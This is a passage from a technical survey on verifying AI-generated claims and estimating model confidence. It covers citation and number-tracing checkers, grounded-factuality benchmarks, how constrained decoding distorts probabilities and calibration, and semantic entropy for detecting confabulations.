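Other rules did more harm. One called for a second review whenever a claim seemed to report what somebody had said, but it treated "states" as a verb in a claim that 35 percent of revenue goes to states in Nigeria. The rules together lowered the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65 out of 100. Comparing a checker's verdicts before and after each rule is therefore useful, because overall accuracy doesn't show which part caused an error.

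### Existence, presence and support

A checker can test a citation at three levels, and constraints can already guarantee two of them.

| Test | Question | Constraint that guarantees a pass | Result for the 4.2 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is the cited source real? | A closed list of identifiers | Pass |
| Presence | Does the value or quotation appear in it? | A copying mask | Pass |
| Support | Does the source support this claim? | None | Fail |

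Checking that citations exist is useful when the model generated them without constraints, as in many legal documents. Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a free tool that takes a legal citation and shows the user the case, if it exists. A version for developers checks every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find. A flagged case may still be real if the database is incomplete.

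The tool doesn't check whether a case supports the lawyer's point. Hicks leaves that to a careful reader. It also doesn't show whether a later court overturned the decision. To find that out, lawyers use another kind of database called a citator.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a tool meant to automate the support test too. It extracts a document's citations, then checks whether each case is authentic and supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings with false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much reading the tool could replace.

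Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give an example from their own company of why checking for existence and presence is not enough. An AI-drafted message, which nobody checked before it went out, credited an attorney with litigating an appeal that he had only written about. The case and the attorney were both real, and an article connected them.

### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

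*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a number passes a presence test without support. It used a public benchmark in which nine AI agents ran experiments and wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. A language model had judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 submissions passed its integrity criteria.

The researchers first re-analysed these judgments by criterion. With the four repeats combined, submissions failed 52 percent of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, 38 percent of those on whether its numbers were traceable, and only 1 percent of those for hard-coded results. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

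They then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable to the result that the paper described, 47 came from the wrong source in the agent's files, and 6 had no source there. Numbers from the wrong source therefore made up 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, a share of 81 percent after correcting for how the researchers sampled the claims.

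One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the number came from a run of the baseline. Another reported 1.57 as a multiplier for computing overhead, but in the matching entry 1.57 was the time a step took, in seconds.

A presence test caught few of these errors, accepting 87 percent of the unsupported claims in one sample and 95 percent in the other. The files contained so many numbers that about 88 percent of deliberately altered values also matched a number in them. A mask that forced the agents to copy every number from their files would enforce the same property that the presence test checks, so it would allow all 47 misattributed numbers.

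Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It finds every entry in the result files whose value rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number with the words that label each entry. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set that labels the entry, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

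3. It repeats the search for up to ten altered values close to the original.
4. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered value.

For instance, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

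The revenue example shows how the checker can certify a false claim. Suppose the files list revenue_2023 as 3.6 and revenue_2024 as 4.2, and the words around the false claim are just "revenue" and "2023". The entry for 4.2 shares one word with the claim, out of three different words in total, so it scores 1/(√3 × √2), or 0.41, which is well above the threshold. The altered values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 above and below 4.2, so they happen to include 3.6, which scores 1 and stops the certification. If the right figure were 3.5, no altered value would match it, and the checker would certify the error. Real contexts contain more words, which makes the overlap more informative.

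The checker still worked well on the labelled claims. The researchers compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the labelling instructions, the text around the number and the three best-matching entries.

| Test | Traceable claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |
| Context-based checker | 49% | 13% |

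The context-based checker certified 85 claims, 78 of which were traceable. The language model accepted far more of the traceable claims, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. All 19 were misattributions. The two worked best together. Among claims the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

The main drawback of the stricter checker is that it leaves most claims undecided. The sample deliberately included many certified claims, but in an ordinary paper the checker would certify only about 23 percent of the numbers. Most of the uncertified numbers are traceable too. Treating them as false would reject more good claims than bad ones, so a pipeline should send them to a person or another checker.

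When the researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions, it certified 76 percent of the numbers from an agent based on GPT-6 Astra but only 14 percent of those from Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark's judge had rated Opus highly, perhaps because it checked only a few headline numbers per paper. Testing whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would not have revealed the difference, since 99 percent of Opus's numbers did. Uncertified claims are not necessarily wrong, however. Of the 14 that the researchers read, some were traceable and others were values that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

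The study covers one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94 percent of the 48 claims they both labelled. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims, every change was to "wrong source", so the original labels may understate misattribution.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having a program insert numbers from the result files instead of having the agent retype them, and they expect this to remove most of the misattribution. That may be optimistic, because the agent could still choose the wrong entry. But the entry's label would be recorded, so an error such as using "revenue_2024" in a sentence about 2023 would be easy to spot.

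### How accurate current checkers are

The usual benchmark for checkers combines 11 datasets of documents and claims, with a human label for whether the document supports each claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this ability grounded factuality. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of supported claims that the checker accepts:

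$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{catch rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

Random guessing scores 50 percent. A checker like the one imagined at the start, with a catch rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, would score 80 percent, about the same as the best systems. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the top five systems on the leaderboard scored between 78.5 and 79.5 percent in mid-November 2026. All five are "decision models", which companies introduced in 2026 and which answer a question with a probability instead of text.

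Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker, GauntletScore, that combines several models. It splits a claim into parts and queries two decision models about them. It also uses a general model unless both decision models classify the claim as supported with high confidence, and it counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on all 29,320 claims in the benchmark's test set and compared it with each decision model alone.

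| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% | 79.5% |
| Decision model A alone | 66.6% | 10.9% | 77.9% |
| Decision model B alone | 66.3% | 11.6% | 77.3% |

The combined system caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. On a sample of the claims, the general model alone did about as well, so the combined system has no clear advantage in accuracy over a single strong judge, though it does keep a record of the answers behind each verdict.

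Results also vary a lot between datasets. On news summaries of several sentences, where one detail was often wrong, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and decision model A caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71 percent of the supported claims, while model A accepted 88 percent. GauntletScore often rejected fair paraphrases or rejected claims over a trivial missing detail. Across the benchmark, a rule that compared numbers caught only 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones.

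A checker with good detection and false-alarm rates can still create a lot of work when errors are rare. In the largest dataset, only about 8 percent of the claims were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91 percent of them but also flagged 15 percent of the supported claims, so about two thirds of the claims it flagged were supported.

Judges with nearly the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that builds AI assistants, compared a decision model with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. The two models had similar balanced accuracy, at 73.3 and 73.8 percent, but the decision model let through 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra only 14.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra is the better judge for a pipeline meant to stop unsupported claims, but it costs 187 times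 as much, at $8.93 per thousand claims compared with about 5 cents.

A good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a checker can verify claims that require reasoning, such as converting units or adding up figures from a table. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the development set, and in most explanations it only matched a passage to the claim. It used several steps to verify a claim in at most 0.9 percent of cases in any dataset. The researchers may have underestimated how much reasoning the benchmark requires, because they removed the 21 percent of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and these were probably harder.

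The labels contain errors too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reviewed cases from fact-checking benchmarks where at least one of four strong models disagreed with the human label. Some were mislabelled and others were ambiguous, so a checker can lose points for a correct verdict. The benchmark's labels are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Differences of a point or less between checkers' scores probably mean very little.

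### Why checking can be easier than writing

Models that make many mistakes when they write may still be useful as checkers, because recognising a correct answer can be easier than producing one. A checker only has to accept or reject a single candidate instead of choosing from everything it could write, and the claim indicates what to look for in the evidence.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this generation-verification gap for facts that models recall from memory. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

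The same gap appears in larger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose two people propose different scores for a game and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score 70 percent of the time, only the wrong one 2.4 percent, both about 10 percent, and neither about 18 percent.

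Models were worse at verification when facts changed. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training material with new ones and continued training. The models began to give the new answers, but when asked to verify, they often accepted both the new and the old. Nothing in the training material had indicated that the old answers were wrong. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

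A checker that relies on memory could therefore accept both 3.6 million and the corrected 3.9 million as 2023 revenue. Supplying the correction as evidence should help, but the study didn't test models with documents, and the checker could still rely on memory instead.

Using a different model as the checker is of limited help because the two models' errors can overlap. On stock prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. More reasoning didn't solve this problem, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

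### Errors that checkers miss

Even a perfect judge will approve a figure that the source misprints. Similarly, Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that their checker can trace a number to a recorded result, but that the experiment behind it may still have been flawed. A second source can expose such errors if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

A checker that takes one claim at a time also misses omissions. Suppose a company's annual report attributes its revenue growth to the one-time sale of a building. A summary that mentions only the growth would pass every test of support but mislead an investor. *The Warrant Gap* treats such half-truths as a separate problem that its own method does not solve. To find them, a checker would have to start from the source or the question and look for important points missing from the text.

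A checker can't find evidence for some claims, because the document is private, the search missed it, or nobody recorded the result. It can then report only that it found no support, which doesn't mean that the claim is false. A pipeline will lose correct claims if it deletes all of these and let errors through if it keeps them all. The model's own uncertainty might help separate the correct claims from the errors, since estimating it requires no source.

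## How masking changes a model's confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to look at the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. If a pipeline reads these probabilities after masking, it can assign high confidence to an answer that the model gave a low probability before masking.

### A choice between permitted labels

Suppose a model has to label a comment as "joy" or "sadness". It gives "joy" a probability of 0.06 and "sadness" 0.02, and the mask forbids the words that share the other 0.92. The retained mass is 0.08, so after rescaling "joy" has 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, and "sadness" has 0.25. These scores would be the same if the model had given the two labels 0.75 and 0.25 before masking.

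The missing 0.92 might lie on synonyms such as "delight", which support one of the labels, or on "anger", in which case neither label fits. Or the model may have been about to start a sentence with "The", which is not evidence about the comment.

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call the resulting distortion renormalization bias. Their remedy, Semantic Softmax, counts related words towards each label. It takes the model's 50 most probable tokens before masking and gives each token $v$ a weight for each label $l$:

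$$w(v,l) = \max\left(0,\ \text{similarity}(v,l) - \tau\right)$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent the two words in the model's output layer, and equals 1 for identical words. The threshold $\tau$, set at 0.8, excludes words that are only loosely related. The confidence in a label is then

$$P_{\text{sem}}(l) = \frac{\sum_v P(v)\,w(v,l)}{\sum_{l'} \sum_v P(v)\,w(v,l')}$$

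In the example, suppose that 0.30 of the missing probability lies on "grief", which has a similarity of 0.9 to "sadness", and that the rest lies on unrelated words. Each label has a weight of 0.2 for itself, and "grief" has a weight of 0.1 for "sadness". The total for "joy" is 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012, and the total for "sadness" is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.034. The confidence in "sadness" is now 0.74, so the label changes from "joy" to "sadness".

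Badhe and colleagues tested two small models on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, and on comments from Civil Comments whose toxicity human raters disagreed about. On GoEmotions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen-3-1.7B fell from 0.574 to 0.069. On Civil Comments, it fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen-3-1.7B and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi-4-mini. Human raters gave the comment "Fox News is the meaning of nitwit" an average toxicity of 0.70. The masked model scored it 0.93, and Semantic Softmax scored it 0.75.

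The large drop in ECE doesn't prove that discarded synonyms caused all of the overconfidence. Any method that softens extreme scores would lower an overconfident model's ECE, and the comparison doesn't include a simpler one. However, the F1 score for the labels also rose, from 0.229 to 0.267 for Qwen on GoEmotions, so counting related words did more than soften the scores. A perfect F1 score is 1, so most of the labels were probably still wrong.

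The method is sensitive to its threshold. In one set of tests, the ECE was about 0.11 at a threshold of 0.80, 0.15 at 0.70 and 0.18 at 0.85. Badhe and colleagues chose 0.80 because it gave the lowest ECE, so the main results may make the method look somewhat better than it is. They tested only English text and single-token labels, and they warn that the method would be slow for long outputs.

Semantic Softmax also makes the scores add up to one, so it can't show that neither label fits. If all of the missing 0.92 were on unrelated words, the formula would again give 0.75 and 0.25. Only the retained mass, 0.08, would distinguish this comment from an easy one.

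### Probabilities of whole sequences

When the output has several tokens, masking can also change which valid output is most likely. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The three valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/3 once the invalid strings are removed.

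| String | Model's own probability | Product of retained masses | Probability under a mask | Discard invalid strings and draw again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The mask allows either bit at the first step, so the model starts with 1 half the time. Both remaining bits must then be 0, so the string 100 has a probability of one half. The strings that start with 0 share the other half. As with the revenue records earlier, masking divides each output's probability by the product of the retained masses at its steps, so it favours outputs that the mask forced.

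The effect can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-bit strings, where only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1 are valid. A mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

The problem arises from applying the mask one step at a time. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) includes a proof that, at any single step, the rescaled probabilities are as close to the model's own as the constraint permits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But rescaling takes no account of how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) defines the missing quantity, $\Phi(a)$, as the probability that the unconstrained model would finish with a valid output after writing token $a$. The correct probability of the next token is proportional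 to

$$p(a)\,\Phi(a)$$

In the three-bit example, a string that starts with 0 has a 1/2 chance of being valid, and one that starts with 1 has a 1/4 chance. Multiplying each by the model's 1/2 probability for that first bit gives 1/4 and 1/8, so the first bit should be 0 two thirds of the time.

The same paper measures the distortion with Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats that allow only 3 to 24 different outputs. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Total variation was 0.17 in the three-bit example and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 in the JSON tests, so masking could give an output a probability far from the correct one. Because the formats were so small, these figures don't show how large the distortion is for ordinary schemas.

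In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model has to name the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It assigns a probability of 57.44 percent to "matrix_rank", which the installed version no longer has, 19.21 percent to the correct name, "linalg.matrix_rank", and only 0.20 percent to "matrix_power", which does something else. Under a mask, "matrix_power" rises to 57.70 percent and the correct name to only 20.12 percent. The mask permits "matrix" because several valid names start with it, and blocks "rank" only after the model has written "matrix" and can no longer switch to "linalg".

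### Backtracking and lookahead

AdapTrack lets the program return to an earlier token. When the mask blocks "rank", the program recalculates how likely "matrix" should have been as a first token, and the probability falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 percent, and otherwise goes back and draws a different token.

Li and colleagues tested this on functions whose names had changed between versions of another library, TensorFlow. With the newer version, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right name in 7.2 percent of cases without a mask, 18.4 percent with one and 54.9 percent with AdapTrack. On real code from GitHub, the figures were 21.7, 35.6 and 49.3 percent. The gains were smaller in general programming, where the same model's score on one benchmark rose from 64.2 percent with a mask to 69.2 percent with AdapTrack.

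AdapTrack needed about 20 percent more model calls than ordinary masking with the older version of TensorFlow and 60 percent more with the newer one. Limiting backtracking to eight tokens kept most of the gain. Li and colleagues prove that the method preserves the model's relative probabilities, but only among the sequences it has explored. The program treats every continuation as valid until it has checked it.

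Lookahead estimates $\Phi$ in advance to help avoid tokens that are unlikely to lead to a valid ending. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough that a program can calculate its probability of reaching a valid ending from any point, then use the result to adjust the language model's next-token probabilities.

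Lookahead can be combined with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several candidate outputs in parallel. After each token, the program gives every candidate a weight that corrects for the bias in how it was drawn. With an ordinary mask, this weight is the retained mass, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. The program then copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones. The results approach the correct distribution as the number of candidates grows, and lookahead reduces the number needed.

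With 16 candidates, lookahead raised accuracy on a function-calling test from 69.7 to about 71.5 percent. It also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, while ordinary masking added 8 percent to generation time. Preparing the hidden Markov model took another two to five hours of GPU time. A faster version checks whether a valid ending still fits within the token limit but doesn't estimate how probable each ending is. It added 10 percent to generation time and made every output complete, compared with 95.4 percent under an ordinary mask with 16 candidates.

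*The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lighter correction, called SHIM, which multiplies the masked probabilities by an estimated factor. In the five-bit example, this moves the first bit's probabilities from an even split towards the correct 1/17 and 16/17.

Even a perfect repair would restore only the relative probabilities of valid outputs. In the three-bit example, the model puts 5/8 of its probability on invalid strings, and a repaired score of 1/3 doesn't show this. Li et al. and Dang et al. measured accuracy or closeness to the model's distribution, not calibration. A repaired probability is probably a better confidence score than a masked one, but their experiments don't test this.

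### Entropy under constraints

Some pipelines measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Fan, Gao and colleagues measured entropy in a system that recommends web services for a planned application (*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*, 2026). An automaton and a prefix tree restrict the model to names in a catalogue. Entropy was consistently lower with this constraint than without it.

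They also compared the probability of each token written under the constraint with that of the token the model would otherwise have written. The gap grew as fewer of the model's own choices were valid. Where only 20 percent were valid, the average difference in log probability was about 0.5, so the permitted token typically had about 0.6 times the probability of the preferred one.

The constraint lowers entropy by reducing the number of options, and the model may have no more information than before. Fan and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as a reduction in uncertainty, but they did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the model's added confidence was justified. Some of it probably was, because the constraint raised the share of relevant services found in the top five recommendations from 22.4 to 68.5 percent.

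Masking can also raise entropy. If the model assigns probability 0.98 to a forbidden token and 0.01 to each of two permitted ones, the entropy is 0.11 nats before masking and 0.69 after it. A pipeline that treats high entropy as a sign of doubt would then flag the chosen token, even though the model was almost certain before masking and the forbidden token may have differed from a permitted one only in form.

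### When the model's own confidence is a poor guide

Reading the probabilities before masking avoids these distortions, but the original confidence may not be reliable either. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied models that correct English-to-Sinhala machine translations. They used a soft constraint that penalises any token not found in the nearby part of the first translation. A penalty of 2, for example, multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

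One version applied the same penalty everywhere. Another relaxed it where the model gave nearby words in the first translation a low probability, and a third relaxed it where the model's entropy was low. If confidence were a good sign of a useful edit, the second and third versions should have done better than the first. The results below, for Gemma 3 1B, show roughly how many edits per 100 words a person would still need to make to reach the reference translation.

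| Method | Literature, good first translation | Poor first translation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first translation | 24.98 | 59.19 |
| Model edits without a penalty | 25.85 | 56.89 |
| Penalty relaxed at low entropy | 25.72 | 56.99 |
| Penalty relaxed by token probability | 25.37 | 56.58 |
| Fixed penalty | 24.98 | 55.21 |

The fixed penalty did best on both the good and the poor translations. On the good translations, it did so only by preventing nearly all harmful edits, and the result was no better than the unedited text. The poor translations are a more informative test because editing improved them, and the fixed penalty still beat both alternatives. The ranking was the same for English–Marathi, and softening the model's probabilities before applying the penalties did not change the ranking in the Sinhala tests.

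A possible reason is that the model was about as confident in unnecessary edits as in useful ones. On the literary texts, useful edits had an average token probability of 0.81 and unnecessary ones 0.80. On the poor translations, the gap was wider, at 0.84 and 0.77, so confidence helped somewhat to distinguish them, but unnecessary edits were over five times as common as useful ones. Some of the "unnecessary" edits may have been good paraphrases, because when the first translation already matched the reference, the study counted any departure from it as an error.

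The study shows that unmasked confidence can be too weak to guide a constraint, at least in small models trained on inconsistent corrections. It doesn't show that masking harms calibration, because it used soft penalties and controlled them with the model's confidence from before the penalty was applied.

### Constraints that improve calibration

A constraint can also improve calibration. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in a model's reasoning that predict high confidence in its answer to a multiple-choice question. For one model, these included "options hmm" and "answer wait let". They then either lowered the phrases' scores by a fixed amount during generation or forbade the phrases.

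Lowering the scores of certain phrases in the reasoning, a soft constraint, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in several of the five models tested and mostly left accuracy unchanged. Forbidding the same phrases, a hard constraint, did not reliably reduce the ECE, and accuracy fell substantially for Qwen2.5.

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence, but their main experiment makes this explanation less certain. It used instructions in the prompt instead of changing the scores. Telling models to avoid the phrases lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in six of seven models, but telling them to use the phrases also lowered it in five. For Phi-4 mini, the ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 when it avoided the phrases and to 0.132 when it used them, although accuracy was 65.4 percent in the first case and 24.5 percent in the second. These results suggest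 that changing the prompt had other effects too.

Their confidence scores are also the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options, which is the same rescaling a mask applies. The experiments show what happens when a constraint changes the reasoning before an answer, but not how much the rescaling itself distorts the score.

### Using confidence from constrained output

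The first precaution is to record the retained mass at every step. Applying a mask already requires the model's full distribution, so this should add little overhead if the developer has access to that distribution. The developer can also use the record to estimate Reddy and colleagues' measure of how far the mask shifts the model's probabilities.

The retained mass is most useful at the tokens that carry the content. A low value where the model has to choose between "joy" and "sadness" is more worrying than one at the opening brace of a record, which may only mean that the model was about to write "Here is the answer". Multiplying all the values together would mix these two cases. A high value doesn't prove that the answer is correct. In the revenue record, the mask permits both 3.6 and 4.2, so the retained mass can be close to 1 even when the model picks the wrong one. These are inferences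 from how masks work, since none of these studies tested the retained mass as a predictor of errors.

Calculating confidence from the probabilities before masking is also safer. For "matrix_power", multiplying the unmasked probabilities gives 0.20 percent, a clear warning, while the masked score is 57.70 percent. However, the unmasked score can be too low when the model spreads its probability over synonyms or different layouts. For example, 0.06 might be too low for the label "joy" if much of the probability removed by masking was on "delight".

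Methods that sample several answers and measure how much they agree, such as semantic entropy, probably have the same distortion if the model writes the samples under a mask. In the three-bit example, half of the samples would be 100, wrongly suggesting that the model prefers it. Weighting each sample by its product of retained masses would correct this. In a typical set of four samples, 001 and 010 would each appear once with a weight of 1/2, and 100 would appear twice with a weight of 1/4 each time, so all three strings would count equally. These weights are exact, but with long outputs a few samples might carry nearly all the weight.

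Developers should recalibrate confidence scores on outputs generated under the same constraint that the pipeline will use. To do this, they collect constrained outputs, check which are correct, and replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score. If only 55 percent of labels with a masked score of 0.75 are correct, the pipeline should report 0.55. A correction fitted to free text may not work for constrained outputs. Even adding an option to a list can change the scores, so developers would have to recalibrate when the schema changes.

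Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score, such as the useful and unnecessary edits at about 0.8. Adding the retained mass as a second input might sometimes help. If two labels both have a masked score of 0.75 but retained masses of 0.95 and 0.08, the second is probably wrong more often. A developer could test this on a few hundred constrained outputs with known answers.

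## Uncertainty estimates as a check without sources

Suppose a pipeline prompts a model for a company's 2023 revenue when no annual report is available, and the model answers "3.6 million euros". The model may have learned the figure in training or made it up. Its uncertainty can help tell these cases apart, because a made-up answer often changes when the pipeline repeats the prompt.

### Signals that need no document

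Token probability requires the least extra computation of any uncertainty signal, since the model already calculates it to generate the answer. A program can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which penalises long answers, or average their logarithms, which corrects for length.

The model can also state its confidence, such as "90% sure". In a variant called P(True), the prompt contains the model's own answer and a question about whether it is true, and the score is the probability the model gives to the token "True". Such scores are often too high. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that models also gave high average confidence to alternative answers they had generated themselves. A model that is 80% sure a company's revenue for a given year was 3.6 million and 80% sure it was 4.2 million contradicts itself, because only one figure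 can be correct.

To measure agreement, a program sends the model the same question several times with random sampling and counts how many answers match. This works without access to token probabilities, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

Researchers usually compare these signals by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

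### Semantic entropy

Counting matches is difficult when the answers are sentences, because "3.6 million euros" and "Revenue came to EUR 3.6m" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the standard solution, which builds on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers:

1. The model answers the question several times, with random sampling. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for single questions.
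2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes their entropy.

If $P(s)$ is the model's probability for answer $s$ and $C_i$ is the $i$-th group, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s)}$$

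When token probabilities aren't available, a discrete version sets $P(C_i)$ to the share of samples in the group.

For example, suppose that six of ten answers give the revenue as 3.6 million, three as 4.2 million and one as 3.9 million. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. A program that compared only the wording could get 2.30 even if every answer meant 3.6 million. The agreement score here is 0.6, the share of answers in the largest group. It would still be 0.6 if the other four answers gave four different figures, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.23.

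The method depends on grouping answers sensibly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). The models were small or are now old, but they answered from memory, so a source-based checker would have had nothing to compare their answers with.

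Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim. On 150 claims, this method had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was true.

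### Errors the model repeats

Resampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of this limitation. It defines an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC values for four models on two sets of questions.

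| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Trained probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition, since samples that all agree have an entropy of about zero. The drop for token probability and P(True) is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts errors from a model's internal activations, did better but needs labelled answers for training.

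Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. Checking for agreement between samples may therefore become less useful as models improve, because it will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. In code generation, too, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that disagreement across several models generally predicted errors better than disagreement among one model's outputs. But the overlapping errors that Davidson and colleagues found on stock prices suggest that the benefit varies by topic.

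Popular misconceptions are hard to detect with uncertainty estimates. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. A source-based checker could catch such an error if it had a document that contradicts it. Likewise, if the model misreads the revenue report as giving 4.2 million for 2023 in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, but a checker that compares the claim with the report can still find the mistake.

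### Reasoning before the answer

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models' stated confidence with FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. For each question, the models gave a range meant to contain the correct power of ten with a requested probability. When that probability was 99 percent, the ranges contained it only about 65 percent of the time.

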